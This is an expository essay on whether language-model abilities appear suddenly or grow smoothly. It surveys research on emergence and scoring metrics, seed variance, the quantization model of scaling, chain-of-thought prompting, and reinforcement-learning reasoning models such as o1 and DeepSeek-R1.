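Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged that exact matching could hide gradual gains. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that loss on the correct answer fell while scores were still at chance. But they noted that many emergent tasks require only a single choice between options, so errors can't build up over a chain of steps.

All-or-nothing marking can make scores on multiple-choice tasks jump even when the model improves smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, describes such a score as P(Z > τ), the probability that a smoothly changing quantity Z exceeds a threshold τ. For example, if a model raises its probability on the right answer to a two-option question from 45% to 55%, its mark goes from 0 to 1. If this happens on many questions at about the same model size, the average score jumps. Schaeffer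 and colleagues re-scored LaMDA's multiple-choice answers using the probabilities the model had assigned, and the jumps disappeared.

A later experiment points the other way. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and plotted their scores on 12 tasks against pretraining loss. Models with the same loss scored about the same, whatever their size. On eight tasks, scores improved from the start. On the other four, two sets of exam questions and two of mathematical word problems, models stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2, and only then began to improve. That threshold applies only to that text and that way of splitting it into tokens.

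The threshold remained under gentler scoring. For the exam questions, Du and colleagues also tracked the probability on the right option and the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a model's probabilities and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. The Brier score improved before the threshold, but it got no better than 0.75, which is what a model that knows nothing scores by giving each of four options 25% (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²). The models were learning to spread probability more evenly across the options without learning more about the subject, so the early improvement does not support Schaeffer's side.

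This is good evidence that scoring doesn't explain everything, but the team built a broader definition of emergence on it. They re-scored only the exams, not the word problems, and scores climbed gradually past the threshold rather than jumping. Their use of loss does explain why thresholds in model size vary, since a smaller model can reach the same loss by training on more text. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model from Meta beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU with less compute.

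Whether a model gains an ability also depends partly on chance. A setting called the seed determines the random numbers training starts from and the order of the training text. Researchers usually train one model per size, so they can't tell whether another seed would have given a different result. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't. As models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually.

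Suppose a successful training run scores 90%, a failed run scores 5%, and the chance of success rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three model sizes. The average score rises steadily, from 22% to 47.5% to 73%. But a researcher who trains one model of each size might well get 5%, 5% and 90%, and report a breakthrough at the largest size. Another researcher using different random seeds might report it at the middle size.

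The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact matching with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit. They also found a minimum size for success. Highly successful runs appeared quite suddenly once the models had three layers, well below the size at which most runs succeeded. These results count against both sides. Better scoring doesn't smooth everything out, because each run either learns the skill or doesn't. But if only one run is trained at each size, the first success may come far above the minimum size.

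Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so for MMLU they took two small Qwen2.5 models, scrambled the top part of each and retrained it with 80 random seeds. When exam questions made up 10% of the training text, the 500-million-parameter model's runs fell into two groups. One group scored near zero because it never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, and the other scored 25% or more. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around chance or better. Part of MMLU's threshold may therefore come from learning the format. But that can't be the whole explanation, because one of the eight tasks that improved smoothly in Du's experiment, a reading test, had a similar format. Du's team attributed the difference to difficulty.

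*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that a claim of emergence is stronger if it survives changes to the metric, the prompt and the subset of questions, as well as a check of the mechanism inside the model. The claim about GPT-3's arithmetic does not survive a change of metric. The claim about exam results does for Du's models, but it seems less secure under a change of prompt because the format of the questions matters so much.

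### Why a smooth cause can still make a real difference

For most purposes, the jump in completed tasks is real even if accuracy per step rises smoothly. A sum with one wrong digit out of five would get 80% credit under a digit-by-digit score, but an accountant can't use it. If a task is useful only when complete, the completion rate is what matters, and a rise from 12% to 82% is a large change in what the model is good for. The same is true of dangerous abilities, since a program that breaks into a computer in 20 steps is harmless until all 20 work.

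Schaeffer's team defined emergence by two properties, sharpness and unpredictability. Their argument mostly weakens the claim of unpredictability. Someone who knows that errors per step are halving at a regular rate can predict when the completion rate will climb steeply, even while it is still near zero.

The rise may not even be fast. If, for illustration, errors per step halved with every tenfold increase in training compute, going from 1.2% to 78% in the table above would take four halvings, or 10,000 times the compute. At the growth rate of 4.1-fold a year that Epoch AI estimated, this would take about six and a half years with no change in method. On a chart showing only the first and last models, it would look like a single leap. Real tasks differ from this arithmetic because agents can notice and fix their mistakes.

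### Many small jumps in one smooth curve

Sudden changes can also add up to a smooth curve. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) supposed that models learn in indivisible pieces, which they called quanta. Each is a fact or a small skill that a model either has or lacks. In their account, a model learns the most useful quanta first, and the kth most useful one helps with a share of predictions proportional to k^−(α+1), where α is a positive constant. If each quantum lowers the loss by the same amount on the predictions that need it, the avoidable loss left after n quanta is proportional to n^−α. If each quantum also takes up the same number of parameters, the loss falls as a power of model size, as in Kaplan's formula.

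They demonstrated this with an artificial task made up of 500 subtasks. In each, the network had to determine whether three particular binary digits contained an odd or even number of ones. With α = 0.4, the most common subtask makes up about 35% of the examples, the tenth about 1.4% and the hundredth about 0.05%. On most subtasks, the network went abruptly from failure to success once it had enough data or was large enough. The total loss still followed a smooth power law, because learning a subtask as rare as the hundredth barely changes the average.

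Real language models fit this theory less neatly. In the Pythia family of open models, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some words dropped sharply at one model size, but the loss on most words improved at several sizes. They suggested that predicting each of these words takes many pieces of knowledge. They also grouped 10,000 of the smallest model's predictions by which parameters each would adjust, hoping that each group would correspond to one skill. The theory implied that group sizes should fall off with an exponent of about −1.08. They measured −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2, which is weak support for the theory. They said their riskiest assumption was probably that everything comes in discrete pieces, and accepted that a smooth process might be the simpler explanation.

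*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives the power-law spread of subtasks from the structure of data, but its model implies that networks learn many subtasks gradually in parallel rather than strictly one after another. According to *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025), the quantization model predicts the effect of model size well but usually underestimates how fast loss falls with more training steps.

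If the quantization model is roughly right, it explains why scores jump on some benchmarks and not on others. Scores jump when a benchmark depends on one piece of knowledge, or on several that models learn at about the same size, and rise gradually when it depends on pieces learned at widely different sizes. Someone who could estimate how often a skill helps to predict training text could, in principle, forecast when models will acquire it.

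Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, looked for such jumps during the training of a single model rather than between models of different sizes. Training moves a model through a space with one dimension for every parameter. Their method, POLCA, finds the directions in this space along which the slope of the loss changes most sharply. It then calculates how much movement along each direction changed the loss on each example, and groups the examples whose losses changed at similar times.

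Their first test used a 9-million-parameter transformer learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss curves separated units, tens, hundreds and thousands, but did not isolate carrying a 1, which made up at most about half of any group. With POLCA, one group was 97% carrying. In 35.5% of the POLCA groups, the breakthrough began after the ordinary loss had levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss showed this. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia, the groups matched points of grammar, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

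The count of hidden breakthroughs uses the moment when each curve speeds up most, however small the change, so it is better evidence that learning continues out of sight than that learning is sudden. Many of the plotted curves show sharp drops, but all the models were tiny. Kangaslahti and colleagues say that larger ones would probably need a way of choosing directions that takes less compute.

These studies give little support to the popular view that capability grows in steps. The jumps in them are about as big as a rule of grammar or arithmetic, and a model may learn an enormous number of them. If the jumps arrive in a regular order, their sum is smooth enough to extrapolate. Overall capability can therefore grow smoothly even when a model learns individual abilities suddenly.

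### Predicting abilities from weaker models

If steep rises in ability follow from smooth quantities, it should be possible to forecast stronger models' performance from weaker models' results. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) tests this on about 100 public models. Developers differ in how efficiently they turn compute into ability, so models from different families don't fall on one line when ability is plotted against compute. Ruan's team therefore compared models by their scores on standard benchmarks.

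One study analysed the scores of 77 models from 21 families on tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming, looking for a few underlying numbers that would reproduce most of the scores. One number accounted for nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three for about 97%, which lends some support to summing up a model with a capability index. The first number behaves like a measure of general ability, while the other two emphasise reasoning and programming. Within each family, general ability rose almost in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.

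The method has two equations:

- S = θ log C + ν, where S is a model's ability, C is its training compute, and θ and ν depend on the model family
- log(P / (1 − P)) = βS + α, where P is the success rate on some harder task, and β and α depend on the task but are the same for every family

The second equation describes an S-shaped curve. Suppose each unit of ability adds 2 to the left-hand side, and the weakest model succeeds 1% of the time. The next three models, each one unit stronger, would succeed about 7%, 36% and 80% of the time. A forecaster who drew a straight line through the first two results would expect the next two to be 13% and 19%, while one who used the S-curve would correctly expect about 36% and 80%.

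Ruan and colleagues report that such curves worked well on models not used to fit them. From models weaker than GPT-3.5, they precisely predicted GPT-4's results on two collections of agent tasks, and found that programming ability mattered most for these tasks. From models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they predicted how much stronger models would gain from chain-of-thought prompting, and from sampling many answers and keeping the most common. They also predicted several of the supposedly emergent abilities from similarly weak models. So even the benefit of a new technique can grow predictably with a model's ability, although in 2022 it seemed to appear at a threshold.

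Predicting the performance of existing models is easier than forecasting that of future ones, because researchers can adjust a method until it works. Ruan's team guarded against this by publishing their fitted curves in advance and promising to check them against future models. The original tests date from May 2024, before OpenAI released o1, so they provide little evidence about models trained mainly to reason. Researchers can use the curves to forecast how well a known technique will work on a stronger model, but not to predict new techniques. The method also requires at least a few models that score above chance. If every model in the sample scores at chance, as Du's did on exam questions while their loss was above 2.2, there is no trend to extrapolate.

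## Was chain-of-thought prompting a step?

Chain-of-thought prompting is the easiest of the supposed steps to isolate, because it changes a model's score without changing the model. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added written reasoning to the examples in a prompt and left the models' parameters unchanged, so any gain came from how people used the models.

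### The same question with and without reasoning

In 2022, researchers usually prompted a model with several questions and their answers, followed by a new question. Wei and colleagues kept the questions and put the working into each answer. This is one of their pairs in shortened form:

| | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
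| Example answer | 11 | 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11, so 11 |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6. How many are left? | The same |
| Model's answer | 27 | 23 − 20 = 3, and 3 + 6 = 9, so 9 |

They wrote eight such examples by hand and used the same eight for four collections of maths word problems. The hardest was GSM8K, whose grade-school problems take several steps. These are some of the scores on it:

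| Model | Parameters | Answer only | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

With chain-of-thought prompting, the largest PaLM model more than tripled its score. Small models did slightly worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and then followed it to a wrong answer. The gain also depended on the problem. The largest PaLM scored 94.1% on one-step problems with or without chain-of-thought prompting, while its score on MultiArith, a set of multi-step problems, rose from 42.2% to 94.7%.

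Wei and colleagues concluded that the technique helps only models with around 100 billion parameters. But in their own results, PaLM with 62 billion parameters gained 20 points, while LaMDA, at more than twice the size, gained 8. Size also doesn't fully explain the jump between the two GPT-3 models. Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that OpenAI had fine-tuned the largest one on data up to June 2021 and the smaller ones on data up to October 2019. Ruan's team later found that results from weaker models could predict the benefit, as with other apparent thresholds.

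### Ruling out simpler explanations

On GSM8K, the largest LaMDA model scored 6.5% when the prompt's examples gave only answers and 14.3% when they included written steps. The gain may have come from the extra computation that more tokens allow, or the written reasoning may have helped the model recall relevant facts. Wei's team tested these explanations with altered prompts.

- When the examples had a row of dots in place of the reasoning, as long as the equation the problem needed, it scored 6.4%.
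- When the reasoning came after the answer, it scored 6.1%. The model could still recall the same facts but could no longer use the steps to reach the answer.
- When the examples showed only an equation before the answer, it scored 5.4%.

The equation did help on easier collections such as SVAMP, where it raised the score from 29.5% to 35.1%, close to the 36.7% reached with full reasoning. GSM8K problems seem too hard to turn into an equation in one go, so the model needs ordinary language to work out what to calculate.

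The exact wording of the examples usually mattered less. When three people each wrote their own, LaMDA's score ranged from 14.3% to 17.6%. But when the team tried to get models to reverse a list of five items, two members failed to write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. The two failures alone would have been poor evidence that the models lacked the ability.

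Kojima and colleagues then removed the examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and used a second prompt to extract the final answer. With OpenAI's largest instruction-trained GPT-3, the MultiArith score rose from 17.7% to 78.7%, and the GSM8K score roughly quadrupled, from 10.4% to 40.7%. On GSM8K, the model scored only 15.6% when given eight examples without reasoning, and 48.7% when given eight worked examples. Adding the sentence therefore gave about four-fifths of the improvement on GSM8K that worked examples gave over a bare question.

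Some of their other gains came partly from how they asked for the answer. On a task about whether a coin is still heads up after several flips, the model scored 12.8% without reasoning and 91.4% with it. But guessing would score 50%, and asking for the answer differently raised the score without reasoning to 53.8%. The same change eliminated an apparent 42-point gain on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several facts, but the arithmetic gains remained.

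### Why writing helps a transformer

A transformer passes each token through a fixed stack of layers, and each layer can use only results from the layers below it. A network with 100 layers can therefore perform roughly 100 dependent stages of calculation before it produces the next token, however hard the question is. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but that doesn't help when one calculation depends on the result of another. When the model writes down a result, it can read that result back in at the bottom of the stack and use all 100 layers for the next calculation.

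The natural way to track five cups through 200 shuffles is to update their order after each shuffle, which takes 200 dependent steps. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained small transformers on a similar task. Accuracy mostly stayed around 20% without written steps, no better than guessing among five options, but models that wrote out the steps solved the task well. The extra information during training was not enough to explain this, because other models that received the same partial results as training targets but never read their own results back in also failed.

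Li's team also proved that a transformer writing T steps can perform any calculation that a circuit of T logic gates can. In their construction, each written token records the output of one gate. Without written steps, a transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision can't even determine whether a long enough string of binary digits contains an odd number of ones. The proof lets the network's width grow with the logarithm of the input length. It also allows different parameters for every input length, whereas a real model uses one set for all lengths.

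Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the power of a transformer depends on the number of written steps. For an input of n tokens, leaving out constant factors, they found:

| Written steps | For n = 1,000 | What a transformer can do |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot follow every process that moves between a fixed set of states, such as the shuffled cups |
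| log n | about 10 | Little more; it still can't tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets |
| n | 1,000 | Can follow any process with a fixed set of states |
| n² | 1 million | Can solve the one-way-street problem |
| Any polynomial in n | no single figure | Can solve exactly those problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time |

In theory, therefore, writing out a few steps adds almost nothing on a long problem, and the added power comes from chains that get longer as the problem does. The positive results assume that numerical precision grows with the logarithm of the length, that each attention head averages evenly over the tokens it selects, and that the network rescales its internal numbers in a slightly modified way. The negative results depend on unproved conjectures about which problems can be solved in parallel. *On the Expressive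 Power of Transformers* (August 2026), an overview, still describes the larger classes of problems only as "believed" to be harder.

Merrill and Sabharwal also warn that their positive results concern what some setting of the parameters could do. Training might never find that setting.

Wei's team took the failure of the row of dots as evidence that extra computation alone did not explain the gain. Under Li and colleagues' theory, the dots failed because, although they add parallel computation, they carry no intermediate result from one token to the next and so don't lengthen the chain of dependent steps.

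Writing is only one way to lengthen that chain. *Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (2025) describes a class of nested questions that a transformer of fixed depth can answer only with written steps. A transformer can answer them directly if its depth grows with the logarithm of the question's length, so each doubling of the length would add only a fixed number of layers. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) describes a network that runs its internal results through the same layers repeatedly without turning them into words. Larger or differently built networks could have achieved part of the same gain, so chain of thought looks more like the option that needed the fewest resources in 2022 than a unique breakthrough.

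### How narrow the gain was

Researchers tested the technique mostly on mathematics, which flattered it. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers. Written reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, the average went from 56.1% to 56.8%. They then ran their own tests with 14 models and 20 sets of questions:

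| Type of task | Immediate answer | With written steps | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 22.6% | 50.2% | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | 45.2% | 56.1% | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3% | 77.5% | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning, such as murder mysteries | 58.3% | 60.3% | 2.0 |
| Common sense | 74.8% | 75.7% | 0.9 |

Even on MMLU, a knowledge benchmark, chain-of-thought prompting helped mostly with calculation. As much as 95% of the improvement came from items where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

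To find out how the written steps helped, Sprague and colleagues tested planning separately from execution. The model first turned a problem into a short program. It then gave the result at once, worked through the program in writing, or passed the program to software that ran it. On many of the problem sets, having a plan explained little of the gain from chain of thought, and most of the gain came from working through the plan in writing. Software usually executed the plan even better, and they call chain of thought "a poor (but universal) approximation" to such software.

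The averages hide a difference between strong and weak models, though. On soft reasoning, GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 74.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.6% to 75.7%, while the smaller Qwen 2 model fell from 54.4% to 49.4%. The average gain of 2 points across 14 models therefore understates how much written reasoning could help the best models of 2024 outside mathematics. None of the 14 was a reasoning model, so the results don't show how much training could increase the benefit.

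### Why the prompt stopped mattering

In 2022 a model usually answered at once unless someone prompted it to reason. Sprague's team noted that by 2024, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out their reasoning by default when given a suitable problem, because their developers had trained them to do so during post-training. To measure how much this reasoning helped, the team had to instruct the models to answer immediately.

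In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School tested how much asking a model to think step by step still helped it answer graduate-level science questions. For models not trained specifically to reason, the request generally raised average accuracy a little, but it also made answers more variable and sometimes caused mistakes on questions the model would otherwise have got right. For reasoning models, it brought little or no gain and made responses slower and longer. One set of science questions is too narrow to establish a general rule, but the result is what one would expect if the models were already reasoning step by step without being asked.

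The sentence "Let's think step by step" added 30 points on GSM8K in 2022, but it adds almost nothing to a model that already reasons without it. The written reasoning itself still added 28 points on mathematics in Sprague's tests.

### Level jump, slope change or new input?

Chain-of-thought prompting clearly produced a level jump in a given model's multi-step arithmetic, but it improved much less on the best previous result. The previous record on GSM8K was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained on such problems and combined with a second model to check its answers. With chain-of-thought prompting, PaLM scored 56.9% and Codex, an OpenAI model for writing programs, scored 63.1%. The advance was mainly that these models needed only eight examples and no special training. The idea of written steps was not new in 2022, since researchers had been training models to produce them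 since at least 2017.

The size of the jump also depends on the measure. If Sprague's five types of task are weighted equally, the average score rises by about 9 points, and mathematics accounts for 60% of that rise. A capability index with many maths tests would therefore show a large step, while one built on commonsense tests would barely change.

The rough compute-equivalent gain from chain-of-thought prompting also varies widely by task. PaLM's answer-only scores on GSM8K at its three sizes fit the kind of S-curve that Ruan and colleagues used. If that curve continued, PaLM would have to be about 200 times larger than its biggest version to reach 57% without written steps, which would take about 200 times the training compute if the amount of training text stayed the same. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, written steps raised the largest model's score only from 78.1% to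 79.9%, and the same calculation gives a gain of about 1.5-fold. Curves through two or three points can be badly wrong, but that is unlikely to explain a difference this large. Aschenbrenner's figure of more than tenfold is plausible for mathematics and reasoning problems but far too high for common sense.

Whether chain-of-thought prompting changed the slope depends on whether scores are plotted against model size or time. GSM8K scores rise much more steeply with model size when the models write out their steps, from 4% to 30% to 57% across the three PaLM models. The prompt alone gives little reason to expect a lasting change in the slope over time. Adopting it requires only longer answers, so the whole field could do so within months, and the gain from adoption would come only once. Larger models would then continue to benefit more from it until they answered every question correctly.

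There is a better case that chain-of-thought prompting added a new input, test-time compute. Kojima and colleagues report that PaLM scored 43.0% on GSM8K with their one-sentence prompt and 70.1% when it sampled many chains of reasoning and kept the most common answer. With worked examples, the same procedure raised the score from 56.9% to 74.4%. Test-time compute could now improve accuracy on problems where a model that answered immediately had no way to use it. But a prompt gives only loose control over this input. A model that imitates eight short solutions will write another short solution, and the prompt doesn't teach it to make good use of a chain a hundred times longer.

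### Did the prompt create an ability or reveal one?

Kojima's team argued that the ability was already hidden in the model. Wei's team drew a similar conclusion and called standard prompting only a "lower bound" on what models can do. The strongest evidence for this view is that a single sentence with no information about arithmetic produced most of the gain. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which worked examples with incorrect reasoning still helped. If the examples had been teaching the model to solve problems, wrong ones should have removed the benefit.

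In *Unveiling the Statistical Foundations of Chain-of-Thought Prompting Methods*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically how examples in a prompt can reveal an ability the model already has. In one case, the unstated task is to double a country's telephone code. When the examples included reasoning, such as that the US has code 1 so the answer is 2, GPT-3.5 correctly gave 162 for Japan, whose code is 81. It failed when the examples showed only the final numbers. GPT-3.5 could already recall the code and double it, and the written steps helped it identify the task. Under their model, the error from misidentifying the task falls exponentially with the number of examples. Written steps are at least as good as bare answers on average, but can be worse when they carry little information. The proof assumes that pretraining text has the same structure as the prompts, and they acknowledge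 that this may not hold for commercial models.

The theory of serial computation supports the view that, for some tasks, chain-of-thought prompting adds a capability rather than revealing an existing one. If the standard conjectures hold, a transformer of fixed depth can't follow an arbitrarily long series of shuffles and answer immediately, however the prompt is worded. The same model can do the task if it writes down its steps.

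It is less clear how far this applies to the 2022 results. The theorems concern inputs that grow without limit, while a GSM8K problem needs only a few steps, and a large model may have enough layers to do them in one pass. When such a model failed, it was more likely because it had never learned to chain those steps internally. The failure of small models suggests that the individual skills came from pretraining. Writing out the steps let the model combine them. The prompt therefore mostly revealed what scale had already produced for school arithmetic, but for long calculations it added a capability that a larger model of the same depth would still have lacked.

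This affects how to read a chart of progress over time. Suppose a model scores 18% by default and 57% when prompted to reason, and its successor, trained to reason unprompted, scores 60%. On a chart of default scores, the successor is 42 points better, but someone who already used the prompt gains only 3. The other 39 points come from the earlier discovery of the prompt, but the chart shows them only once the developer trains a model to reason without it. If companies do this at different times and to different degrees, the chart spreads the gains from the discovery over several years, as it does with the transformer's growing advantage.

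## Did training models to reason add a step or a new quantity to scale?

A prompt can get a model to write out its working, but it does little to teach the model to notice a mistake and start again. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to teach this skill to o1, which it released in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 solved 74% of problems on the AIME, a hard high-school qualifying exam for the US mathematical olympiad, while the earlier GPT-4o solved 9%. Both models had one attempt at each problem.

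### How checkable answers train a model to reason

OpenAI revealed little about how it trained o1, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its method in some detail. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, began with DeepSeek-V3 Base, a model that had been pretrained but not trained further. They gave it problems whose answers a program can check and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. They rewarded it for correct answers in the right format, but didn't show it examples of good reasoning or grade its steps.

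The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model try each problem several times and compares the attempts. An attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts fail, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

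Over the training run, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, or 86.7% when it sampled several answers and kept the most common. Its responses grew steadily longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It suddenly began using the word "wait" much more often, which Guo's team called an "aha moment". Accuracy rose more gradually, and Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* describes the rise as roughly a straight line against the logarithm of training steps.

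This first model, R1-Zero, sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and it wrote poorly outside maths and code. DeepSeek therefore built the released model, R1, in further stages. The table compares its scores on AIME and AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers.

| Stage | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 24.7% |
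| New start from a few thousand conversational examples | 59.0% | 50.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| Training on selected answers, including ordinary writing | 78.1% | 62.1% |
| Reinforcement learning on reasoning and helpfulness (R1) | 79.8% | 87.6% |

The training mostly improved what it rewarded. Reinforcement learning on reasoning raised scores by 15 points on AIME and by less than 6 on AlpacaEval. The last stage, which also rewarded helpfulness, added less than 2 points on AIME and more than 25 on AlpacaEval.

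The gains in o1 were uneven too. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 beat GPT-4o by 33 points in physics, 25 in chemistry and 8 in biology. On MMLU it gained only 3 points, from 88% to 91%. Human raters preferred the early version, o1-preview, for maths and coding, but not for some writing tasks.

### Accuracy against the logarithm of compute

OpenAI published two charts of o1's AIME accuracy, one against reinforcement-learning compute and one against test-time compute. The points on both lie close to a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying compute by the same factor. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* warns readers not to overlook this.

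OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version of the charts included them. Toby Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, read off the slopes:

| What OpenAI increased | Increase | AIME accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking per question, o1 | 100-fold | about 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning, o1 | 100-fold | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
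| Reinforcement learning, o1 and then o3 | 10,000-fold | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

The last row comes from OpenAI's April 2025 launch of o3, its next major reasoning model after o1. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and the result fell close to the line through o1's earlier scores. Progress after o1 was therefore smooth as reinforcement learning increased, whether or not o1 itself was a step.

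The lines can't stay straight forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%, and they often bend before reaching it. In *Compute-Accuracy Pareto Frontiers for Open-Source Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025), Prucs, Csutora and colleagues tested 19 open models on five benchmarks. Accuracy rose with the logarithm of test-time compute and then flattened, below 10¹⁶ operations per question on GSM8K and a set of MATH problems, and at much higher levels on AIME and GPQA. Nearly all the models also used more compute on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. But most points on these charts represent different models, so the curves show the best accuracy available for a given amount of compute, not how much one model improves by reasoning longer.

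### How much pretraining would have matched it?

In August 2025, Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI estimated a compute-equivalent gain for reasoning models. They fitted an S-shaped curve of benchmark score against pretraining compute for OpenAI's GPT models. They found the compute at which the curve reached a reasoning model's score, and divided that by the compute used to train GPT-4o, which the reasoning model was probably built on. For o1-high, the version of o1 set to think for longest, the gain on GPQA Diamond was about 9-fold.

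They repeated the calculation for o1-preview, o1 at medium effort and o3, and added two mathematics benchmarks, the hardest level of MATH and a mock AIME. For Anthropic's models, they assumed Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. The Qwen, DeepSeek and Grok families had too few models for a good curve. The estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of about 10-fold, although the reasoning models probably took under 20% more training compute than their predecessors.

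A tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth in training compute at the usual pace. Ho and Berg thought it was plausibly larger than the gain from the transformer. That is consistent with the earlier 7.2-fold estimate for the transformer, but not with Gundlach's much larger estimate for 2023 training budgets.

One analysis used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with extended thinking on or off, to separate the gains from training and test-time compute. It measured the training gain by comparing 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet with thinking off, and the test-time compute gain by then turning thinking on. The two gains were roughly equal. Because they multiply, each would be about 3.2-fold if the total was 10-fold.

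Ho and Berg called parts of their method "quite suspicious". They had few models to fit, some of which may have seen the test questions in training, and they partly guessed which base model each reasoning model was built on. For example, OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1. The size of the gain also depends on how long the model thinks, so no single figure describes it. Later GPT models benefited from better pretraining methods as well as more compute. The curve attributes all of that improvement to compute, so it overstates the effect of compute and could understate the gain from reasoning.

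The benefit also varied by subject. At its longest thinking length, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a compute-equivalent gain four times as large on the mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. Reasoning models did essentially no better on about a tenth of the benchmarks examined, but gained more than 5 points on most of the others. Scores barely improved on a test of creative writing and a test of guessing where a photograph was taken. Reasoning training should help most on tasks with short, checkable answers. Most benchmarks use such tasks, so they probably overstate the benefit to ordinary work.

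### Better training or longer thinking?

Ord used the same Claude data to argue that most of the improvement came from longer thinking. When Ord plotted accuracy against tokens written, 3.7 Sonnet's scores at different lengths of thinking formed a line, and 3.5 Sonnet lay only slightly below it. That vertical gap is the gain from training when the length of thinking is held fixed. The rest of the gain came from chains about 30 times longer. On the mock AIME, the line rose 30 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, so 30 times the tokens would add about 44 points.

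The two analyses disagree partly because 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as 3.5 Sonnet even with thinking off. Ho and Berg attributed the benefit of the extra tokens to training, while Ord attributed it to thinking. On Ord's line, the extra tokens correspond to a gain of 9 to 14 points.

The gain can't be divided cleanly between training and longer chains of reasoning, because each depends on the other. Training taught the model to make good use of a long chain, which Ord accepts may be reinforcement learning's "most important legacy". Without the long chain, much of that training would have been wasted. The distinction matters more for cost, because a company pays for training once but pays for extra tokens every time someone asks a question.

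Ord argues more broadly that reinforcement learning scales badly. At the slopes above, going from 20% to 80% on AIME takes 100 times as much thinking or 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The early gains were cheap only because companies started with so little reinforcement learning. If it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total training cost from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pretraining. Once the two cost the same, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times. A chart from the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that xAI's spending on the two was already equal. In November 2025, Ord expected cheap scaling to produce perhaps one or two more jumps and then end.

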